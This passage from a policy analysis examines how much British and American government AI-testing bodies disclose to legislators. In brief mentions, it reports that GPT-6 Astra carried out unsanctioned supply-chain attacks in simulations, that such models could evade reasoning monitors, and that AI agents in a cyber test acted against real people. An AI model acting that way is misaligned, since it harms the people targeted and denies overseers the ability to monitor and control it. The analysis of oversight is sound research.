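The American institute's publications since June 2025 fit this explanation. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek's 2025 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. A report on Kimi K2 Thinking brings the total to six. None of these models' developers is among the five with announced agreements with the American institute.

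President Trump's AI Action Plan could explain CAISI's list of publications just as well. The plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as CAISI noted in its report on DeepSeek. If CAISI had published little beyond what the plan required, the list would be the same even if it had no agreements with anyone.

The 2024 reports are evidence that agreements alone do not prevent publication, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed by then. The administration and its priorities changed between those reports and the series on Chinese models. The renegotiated agreements could also contain stricter terms. A full report on an American company's open-weight model would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI has released such a model, gpt-oss, but CAISI has used it only for comparison.

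The explanation mostly doesn't hold in Britain, where AISI has published results that name models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies cooperate with AISI, and some of the results were embarrassing for them.

Companies that cooperate seem more likely to stay anonymous when their safeguards do badly, though there are too few cases to be sure. Both institutes have reported by name how easily Chinese models help with attacks. The worst comparable result in the Trends Report, the ten-minute jailbreak, was for the anonymous Model A. CAISI's charts on GLM-5.2 do name American models in their safeguard results, but those models did better than the Chinese one at refusing sensitive biological questions.

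### How many completed tests became public

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* and ExecutiveGov (2026) both reported correctly. Some secondary accounts wrongly say that the center published that many.

By then the center and its predecessor had published five reports on named models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each report covers one evaluation, they had published fewer than one in eight of their evaluations.

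This figure is rough because NIST has not defined what it counts as an evaluation. If it counts each model separately, the DeepSeek report alone contains seven. The five reports give scores for at least 14 named models, including the American models used for comparison, or about a third of the total. CAISI also used data from 35 models to draw one chart in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the most generous count, most of the evaluations could have contributed to a published chart, though a point on a chart is much less useful to a legislator than a report.

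Evaluations can also vary in how much work they involve. In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing, from automated tests that take a few days to expert attacks and studies with human volunteers that take several weeks. A headline total of 40 evaluations could therefore refer to quick automated runs or long investigations.

The two institutes publish a smaller share of their pre-deployment tests than of their other work. CAISI and its predecessor had published only two reports on such tests, both from 2024.

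The British figures are similar. When AISI published the Trends Report, it had tested more than 30 systems. The titles and summaries on its list of publications identified five of them, or at most one in six: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models in the alignment report. This count leaves out any models named only inside technical papers.

AISI then became more open. By late October 2026 it had published findings on eight more named models, five of them American: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The other three were GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Updating the share would require a new total for completed tests.

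### When the developer also gives an account

Developers describe safety tests in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. The public can compare OpenAI's account of the safety tests on GPT-6 Astra with AISI's, but AISI described its evaluation as new, so the two accounts may not cover exactly the same tests.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. It also disclosed that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, such as when testers instructed them to.

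On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker targets people by tampering with software they rely on.

Both statements can be true, because a model can break fewer rules in total and still break one important rule more often. OpenAI's overall comparison obscures an increase in a single behaviour, and AISI's headline finding does not show whether the model had improved in other ways. AISI's finding also compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, so an MP could not tell from it whether a rival's model was better or worse.

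Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and it clarified which tests it had built after training the model. OpenAI made this useful correction 19 days before AISI's post appeared.

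## What British ministers tell Parliament about the tests

British MPs depend on ministers for anything AISI has not published. Between October 2025 and July 2026, ministers gradually said more about which companies give AISI early access to their models, but almost nothing about what AISI found.

### Which models AISI has tested

In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess how compulsory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and had seen "a clear upward trend" in their capabilities, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. He did not give the assessment or name any model or company.

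Google DeepMind gave AISI its Gemini 3 model before release. On 2 January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", or on which models it can access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

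The MP had asked about models that were already public, so a reply could not have given away a launch date, and a plain yes would not have shown how any model performed. The most sensitive fact a full answer could have revealed is that a company had refused access. If Narayan had confirmed access for two companies and declined to comment on the other two, MPs would have concluded that those two had refused. That may be why he declined to comment on all four, but he did not say which sensitivity applied to which company.

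Ministers soon became less strict about confidentiality. In March, Narayan told an MP that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed vulnerabilities before release, but gave no details (Parallel Parliament). In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

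On 8 July, Narayan told MPs that AISI had early access to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had evaluated all of their recent "core frontier models". The transcript is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He answered the January question for OpenAI and Anthropic but did not mention xAI or Meta.

Narayan did not explain why he could now name the companies. By July, AISI had published results naming Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so there was less left to keep confidential.

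None of these answers contained a score for a named model or described a weakness in its safeguards. Ministers also did not say how long AISI had spent on each model, or whether a company had released one while AISI still had concerns. Even the total number of models tested became out of date. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that officials put it at 16 in November 2024. It was "over 30" in October 2025 and still "over 30" in an answer the following April (Parallel Parliament).

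In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). She asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. But ministers had refused to say whether AISI received xAI's models. This matters because MPs might reasonably ask AISI to test for more kinds of harm if it had tested Grok. If xAI had never handed Grok over, wider tests would not help, and the case for compulsory access would be stronger.

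The most specific statements about the tests at the July hearing came from an MP, the Liberal Democrat Charlie Maynard. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results from a shortened testing period for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and pointed to the "safety cards", presumably the companies' own system cards. This did not fully answer Maynard's point, because AISI can evaluate a model thoroughly without seeing the final version of its safeguards. Narayan offered to send the committee more detail.

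### When AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro

Parliamentarians waited five months to learn when AISI had received one of Google's models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose how outside bodies such as governments take part in testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google did not answer questions in April about whether AISI had tested the model.

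Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them, as TIME reported.

On 2 July an MP asked DSIT for its assessment of whether Google had kept the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, then a minister there, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and was talking to the major developers. She also welcomed a safety framework Google had recently published (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). She gave no assessment and did not mention whether AISI had received the model, though DSIT, as AISI's parent department, could easily have found out.

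Parliamentarians then wrote to Google DeepMind, in a letter that the campaign group PauseAI UK published on 29 August. Press reports gave the number of signatories as 60, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to disclose which government agencies test each model, and when.

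Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among those who had checked Gemini 2.5. It also said it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. Without that detail, most readers would have assumed that AISI had tested the model before its release.

The complaint was stronger on disclosure than on testing. The Seoul text calls for outside evaluators "as appropriate", so Google could argue that it had never promised AISI early access. The head of product for Gemini had also called the release "experimental", with a full safety report to follow. The signatories replied that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. Google had by then given the model to all its free users, so the signatories had the stronger argument on that point.

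The reply to TIME did not make clear whether AISI had asked for the model earlier, what it found, or whether Google changed anything as a result.

AISI missed another release on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, without first giving it to AISI to test. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises the Financial Times article that broke the story. Google had already kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from AISI before launch, so the FT was wrong to call this the first time a company had done so with a major model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was a first for Anthropic.

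Narayan's assurance about recent models was therefore out of date within two months. On 7 September he sent Parliament a long written statement on advanced AI, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), which did not mention Mythos 5.1. MPs raised that model with the Prime Minister the same month. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the press that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release "only last week", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Narayan had refused to give this kind of information in January. The government seems more willing to comment on access when a company has granted it, though there are only a few cases to go on.

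### How findings reach ministers

Narayan told the committee in July that AISI shares its understanding of the models with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can protect critical infrastructure. A minister told the Lords in January 2026 that AISI's findings would inform regulators (Westminster Brief), and Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI shares its understanding with Ofcom, the communications regulator (UK Parliament).

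AISI's letter to Andy Burnham of 29 November 2026 is the clearest evidence that it has influenced a government decision. The next day Burnham announced four principles for an international agreement and a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the letter briefed him on the growing risks. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that his intervention came partly from AISI and partly from conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

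The letter probably did not prompt the decisions, because it was dated Sunday and Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday. He also said he had taken "considerable advice" before the hearing. AISI had most likely been advising him for some time.

AISI also warned in the letter that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times). MPs can see that AISI's advice mattered to a prime minister, but they cannot trace that advice to a particular test.

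The evidence linking a specific finding to a decision is weaker. Narayan's September statement cited AISI's published finding on how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. Later in the statement he listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say the finding had led to the funding.

AISI's findings seem to change what companies do. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI researcher Davies says that companies try to fix the problems AISI finds and then report back. The article also says that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. Narayan had not included this finding about Gemini in his answers to MPs.

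There appears to be no public record of a minister asking a company to delay a model because of an AISI result. Narayan told MPs in July that the government could not stop a release.

### What MPs and peers can do

Any MP or peer can put a written question to the government. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should be as open as possible and refuse information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. But the questioner cannot follow up immediately, and nobody independent rules on whether a refusal was justified. Oral questions allow a follow-up, though usually only one, and the minister can respond by talking about something else.

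Ministers can also volunteer information. In February 2025 Peter Kyle promised to keep both Houses updated on AISI's work (Kyle). Narayan's September 2026 statement was a substantial update, but the one AISI test result in it was four months old and already public. It also covered the cyber test in which AI agents had acted against real people and organisations, but did not name the models, which AISI had already named in its August report.

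Select committees are better placed to press a point because they can question a witness for an hour and publish the transcript. The House gives them the power to send for people, papers and records, but in practice they cannot force a minister to attend or a department to hand over its papers without the backing of the whole House, where the government normally has a majority.

Committees can also write to ministers. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan what confidence the government had in developers' own pre-deployment tests. She wanted a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). No reply appears to be public. When Liam Byrne wrote about AI regulation that month, Narayan (2026) replied briefly and enclosed his own article from The Times.

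MPs had a better opportunity to check companies' claims about testing at the hearing on 13 October. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared at three o'clock, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, followed at four, so MPs could ask him about what the companies had said (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). But the committee's November report still listed the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among ten gaps in the British system (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee).

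A committee can hear evidence in private and keep it out of the published transcript. Narayan could share the extra detail he offered in July this way, since competitors and attackers would not see it. Committee members could ask better questions, but they could not quote the evidence in a debate or use it to explain a vote to constituents. Officials would still normally hold back the most highly classified material. It is not clear whether Narayan sent the detail. Two months after his offer, the committee was still trying to arrange a meeting with AISI.

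The Intelligence and Security Committee is the main body of parliamentarians with access to highly classified material. Its nine members come from both Houses, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 sets out its powers. It oversees the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so the committee could ask what the centre had learned from AISI.

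However, AISI is not an intelligence agency, and the committee's remit beyond the agencies depends on an agreement with the Prime Minister. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information from the committee, and the Prime Minister can keep material out of its published reports. Even if committee members learned that a model had failed a test, they might be unable to tell other MPs and peers.

### Freedom of information

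Anyone, including an MP, can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Departments normally have 20 working days to reply. For some exemptions they must also apply a public interest test, which means releasing the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger. These are the exemptions most likely to matter for AISI:

| Section | What it protects | Public interest test | Likely use for AISI |
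|---|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research intended for publication | Yes | Unfinished evaluations |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No | Exchanges with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 24 | National security | Yes | Methods of attack |
| 35 and 36 | Policy-making and frank advice | Yes | Recommendations to ministers |
| 41 | Information received in confidence | No, but confidentiality law has a public interest defence | A company's account of its safeguards |
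| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | Results that could damage a company's sales |

Section 41 covers only information that a public body obtained from someone else, so it would not normally protect a score that AISI worked out itself. AISI could withhold its own score under section 43, which has no such limit, if publication would be likely to harm the developer's business and the public interest favoured secrecy. A British official may find it easier to withhold such a score than an American one, because the American exemption for commercial information covers only what the government obtained from someone else.

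The public interest test can also slow a reply. The Office for Nuclear Regulation told a requester on 9 June 2026 that it needed more time to apply the test under section 43. It released three documents on 7 July with some information removed (ONR, 2026).

The Information Commissioner, who hears complaints about refused information requests, has sided with DSIT in a case about Amazon. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) records that DSIT was entitled to withhold information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment, for which it had cited sections 36 and 43. DSIT was still AISI's parent department at the time, so the decision is discouraging for anyone who wants AISI's records. But the public has a stronger interest in whether a model can help someone make a weapon than in the details of an investment.

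There appears to be no published response to a request for AISI's testing agreements or unpublished results. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT partly answered a request about the guest list and budget for an AISI conference. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports, based on a later request, that the government had run no trials under its general memorandum with OpenAI in more than seven months. Neither request concerned safety testing of models, so it remains unclear how the Commissioner would weigh the public interest in an AISI result.

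### The argument over saying so little

Narayan's main worry is losing access to the models. He told MPs in July that Britain was the only country outside the United States whose government could test the leading closed models before release. He called this ability "very tenuous" and said it depended on AISI's expertise, not on the law. He was arguing against legislating hastily, though he did not rule out legislation. The fear of losing access is also the main argument for confidentiality.

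The worry is realistic, because Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 without breaking any British law. Discretion also seems to have limited value, since British ministers had said very little about Anthropic's results and the company still left AISI out. According to TNW, British officials suspected that American AI companies more widely were turning protectionist. If they are right, saying less to Parliament would not have helped.

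Critics have long wanted the government at least to name companies that refuse access. A Commons committee asked for this in May 2024, after hearing that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release (Wired-Gov). Naming companies would put pressure on them to allow testing, and would not reveal any test results. The Gemini letter made a similar case the following year. Baroness Kidron, who signed it, wrote that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent".

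Confidentiality is easier to defend for test results, since disclosing a weakness before the company fixes it could help attackers. But this does not explain why Narayan would not tell MPs which companies had given AISI access to models already on the market. Six months later he named OpenAI and Anthropic to them, with no obvious harm to security.

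## The 2026 US order to stop publishing evaluations

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests on AI models. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a separate, classified system for testing how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. The officials reportedly wanted the pause to last while agencies carried out the order. In November, the Associated Press still said that CAISI had stopped publishing, although CAISI had released several reports on Chinese models in the meantime.

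### From the order to the pause

Trump postponed the order in May, hours before the White House was due to announce it. The draft gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, gives the government up to 30 days.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. The directive came amid fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was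 already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but she neither confirmed nor denied the pause. No written instruction appears to be public.

Within days, the administration barred foreigners from using an American model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released as the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the model, and the Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Officials were worried that users could get round the safeguards against cyber-attacks and biological weapons. The Journal's reporter told PBS that this was the first known case of its kind, and that "we don't know a ton of specifics".

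CAISI's job includes testing safeguards, but it published no report on Fable 5. Members of Congress therefore had no official American results showing whether the model's safeguards were worse than its competitors'. They had particular reason to want such results because the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Published results would have helped Congress judge whether officials were responding to a dangerous model or continuing that dispute.

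The order gave agencies until 1 August to set up the classified tests and a voluntary framework for companies. They completed the framework around that date, and its text was later the subject of a freedom of information lawsuit. The pause could have ended then if it was tied to carrying out the order. But nobody seems to have announced its end, and the AP story carried by ABC News three months later treated it as still in force.

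### What the order says

The text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI or tell anyone to stop publishing. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities. They must also determine a threshold above which the government calls a model a "covered frontier model". They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, among others.

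The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The Department of Commerce, which runs the government's main AI testing center, has a say in how the new tests work, but it is not on this shorter list, so it has no guaranteed say in the determination that follows.

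The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director determines. The sentence follows the one about the threshold, so it could mean only that the director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also makes the final decision on each model. That is probably right, because the framework lets companies ask whether a particular model is covered and the order names nobody else who could answer.

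Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies can choose whether to join the framework but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. It quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." In practice the NSA can test a model without the company's help once it is on sale, but it would normally need the company's cooperation to test one before release.

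A company that joins gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which might be companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer three days, while AISI's more demanding tests take several weeks.

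The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It leaves officials and companies to work out what is appropriate and makes no exception for telling Congress.

The order also creates no duty to report to Congress. The agencies may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that passage does not mention legislators. Hickok noted that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a senator could not use it to sue for an assessment.

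Other laws still apply. The NSA, for example, must keep the intelligence committees of both houses informed of its intelligence activities. It is unclear whether testing an American company's product counts as an intelligence activity, and most members of Congress do not sit on those committees.

The Congressional Research Service could explain only part of the new system to Congress. Its 9 July report, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said the order did not define a covered frontier model or make clear who would do the technical work on the benchmarks, and with what resources. The report warned that the system could miss dangerous models if companies declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly or if the review was too short. A committee would need to know the threshold, and which companies had joined, to tell whether any of this had happened.

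The order's tests also cover only cyber capabilities, not whether a model can escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The classified process therefore cannot by itself justify withholding CAISI's results on those subjects, but the reported pause applied to CAISI's model reviews in general.

### What still appeared after June

NIST lists three evaluations released since the pause began, all of Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The AP's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

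The center has also continued to publish guidance. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises developers on what to do when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The last two of the ten practices are to notify the government and to "Share Information Publicly". The center later asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person already knows or can do.

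On 28 October, Scale AI, rather than the center, published test results that included dangerous chemistry. The center chose the subject, and the company developed DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, under a research agreement it signed with the center in 2025. Many of the questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce something useful or harmful.

Scale tested roughly 30 leading models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. These results are useful to a legislator judging whether companies' safeguards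 work in chemistry, but they are Scale's account, not a government assessment.

The AP's statement is much closer to the truth for American models. The center has published no evaluation devoted to one since June, but the last before that was the joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 18 months earlier. Its list of publications would therefore look much the same without the pause. The evidence for the pause is the reporting by the Journal and the AP, which both relied on unnamed sources for their accounts of events inside the government.

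The pause also did not keep every American result secret. The report on GLM-5.2, published five weeks after the reported instruction, included scores for three named American models. Officials may have approved that report as an exception, or they may never have meant the pause to cover Chinese models. The second seems more likely, because CAISI was already supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models under the President's AI Action Plan.

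Some results were delayed even before the 2026 order. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that the center tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release. The results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The same writer noted that the Kimi K3 results came out in days, which suggests that the center can publish quickly when its superiors want it to.

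### The security argument

The administration does not appear to have explained the pause, but there are two serious security arguments for keeping test results secret.

One argument for secrecy is that published tests show adversaries what the government can detect. Suppose the NSA's benchmark contains 50 ways of breaking into computer systems. A foreign intelligence service that read the list would know to use a method that isn't on it. A developer that knew the questions and the passing threshold could also train its model to score just below that threshold. Hickok, who opposes the order's secrecy, accepts that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

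A report on a model's abilities can also advertise the model to criminals. If the government announces that one model on the market writes working attacks far more often than its competitors, criminals learn which one to subscribe to. If it announces that the model's safeguards fail, they learn that it is worth trying to get past them.

The argument about detection is strong for the contents of classified tests but weak for much of what CAISI publishes. NIST describes the center's role as leading unclassified evaluations. Some of the tests it uses are already public, including ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed and CAISI used on both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. According to UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench consists of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. An adversary could learn very little about what the NSA can detect from a model's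 score on it.

The advertising argument is more persuasive, especially before a company has fixed a weakness. Officials had good reason not to describe how users might get past Fable 5's safeguards. Once Anthropic had disabled the model, they had less reason to withhold how often the safeguards failed, because nobody could exploit the failures.

However, the center's reports on Chinese models are hard to reconcile with this argument. In July it reported publicly that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the exploit-writing tasks, and Z.ai cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. If such reports help criminals, this one was riskier than a report on an American model that the developer can still fix or withdraw.

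Officials could reply that American businesses need a warning before they adopt a Chinese model, and that the government cannot quietly persuade Z.ai to fix a problem as it can with Anthropic or OpenAI. This distinction is fair, but it supports delaying a report until the American company has fixed the weakness, not an open-ended pause.

The American pause also could not keep secret the results that another government was publishing. In August and September, AISI published reports on the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, identifying both models by name. Foreign intelligence services and members of Congress could read these reports on a British government website, and Congress could learn more about these models from the British government than from its own.

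Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. This is a reason to protect the details carefully, and perhaps to collect fewer of them. Publishing a failure rate doesn't add to the risk, because no one needs to steal public information.

### What a summary could still show

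A summary can often leave out the dangerous part of a result. Scale published how well models did on DualChem but kept the benchmark's data private. CAISI could similarly report that a model completed 12 of 40 attacks without saying which 12. It could also say whether the developer had improved the safeguards since the test. Some results, such as a sudden jump in a model's ability to help with a particular weapon, would be too sensitive even in summary, but officials could withhold those individually and publish the rest.

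Outside researchers lose a check on companies' claims when the government stops publishing evaluations. That check proved valuable with DeepSeek V4 Pro, where CAISI found a much wider gap with the leading American models than the developer's own figures showed. An American company could present its own results just as favorably. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) made a similar case for open findings, while accepting that the NSA should have a role.

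Hickok also objected that companies in the framework would presumably learn how their own models score, while the public would not. This could put legislators at a disadvantage. If a committee were drafting rules for covered frontier models, a company's lobbyist might know that the company's model had only just passed the threshold and argue for an exemption for borderline cases. The committee would not know how many models were borderline or how dangerous they were.

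The order does not guarantee that companies will learn their scores, though. Agencies share assessments only "as appropriate", and Hickok noted that developers without a security clearance might not see them. A company might then have to fix a weakness without knowing exactly what the NSA had found, in which case the secrecy would make the model less safe.

Critics often compare AI testing with other product testing. The AP cited the federal agency that crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage and shares the data with the public. Hickok mentioned drug approvals and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. The comparison works well for the claim that a company's product is safe, but less well for methods of attack, because a crash test report does not help anyone cause a crash.

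### A center closer to the White House

Chris Fall, who became CAISI's director in April 2026, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director. A part-time acting director is probably in a weak position to argue with the White House about a report.

The evidence that the center now reports informally to a White House office comes from the AP's two anonymous sources. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It said instead that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

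Some people think the new arrangement could help the center by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both, because its budget is small and it played only a minor part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. If evaluators reported to the people who make such decisions, their results might have more influence, even if they never published them.

Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the center's work, and that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The center was also already exposed to political pressure, since it has always answered to a Cabinet secretary, and the delay over DeepSeek-R1 happened inside the Commerce Department. But each additional office that can delay a result makes it less likely that Congress will see it.

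British experience suggests that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish. Jade Leung was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and AISI reported on several named American models during 2026. However, she held a publicly known post. Legislators can learn less about an informal arrangement, because a White House aide can ask for a delay by phone and leave no document for a committee to request. Presidential aides also seldom testify to Congress, and some White House offices are not subject to FOIA.

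The order may no longer be a reliable guide to who makes the decisions. It gives CISA a leading part in designing the classified tests, but in November Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the White House had left the agency out of its AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. CISA keeps its formal role under the order, but a committee that used the text to decide whom to question might call the wrong officials.

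## How the US Congress has sought the evidence

Republicans and Democrats in Congress sent the Trump administration at least four letters about AI testing between June and October 2026. Some of these members had to cite newspapers for basic facts about a center that Congress funds. In November, Congress's auditors published tests of four chatbots, which they had run without telling the companies.

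### Four letters

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, 17 days after the Wall Street Journal reported the order to stop publishing. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

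Budd's reasons mainly concerned competition. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the National Security Agency's role in testing.

Budd set no deadline in his letter, asked no questions and did not request any unpublished results for himself. CAISI published its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 three weeks later, but the President's AI Action Plan already called for reports of that kind, so the letter may have made no difference.

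Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote on 3 August to six senior officials, including the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce. They were responding to the sudden restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June and lifted fully on 30 June. According to the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the department first cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be "a narrow jailbreak finding".

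The senators accepted that the concern might have been real, but objected that nobody could predict when the government would restrict a model. They argued that the uncertainty would drive customers to Chinese alternatives. They also argued on constitutional grounds that the Commerce Department owed Congress a full account of how it had used its export control powers, because Congress had delegated those powers to it.

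The senators asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On evidence, they asked which agencies and officials evaluate models, whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from a danger that justifies restricting a model. They also asked how officials record any changes they tell a company to make, including informal requests.

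But the senators did not ask for a test result in any of their nine questions. They would have learned from a complete answer what standard the government applies. They still could not have judged whether Fable 5 had met it without knowing how often the jailbreak worked, what it allowed users to do, and whether it also worked on competitors' models.

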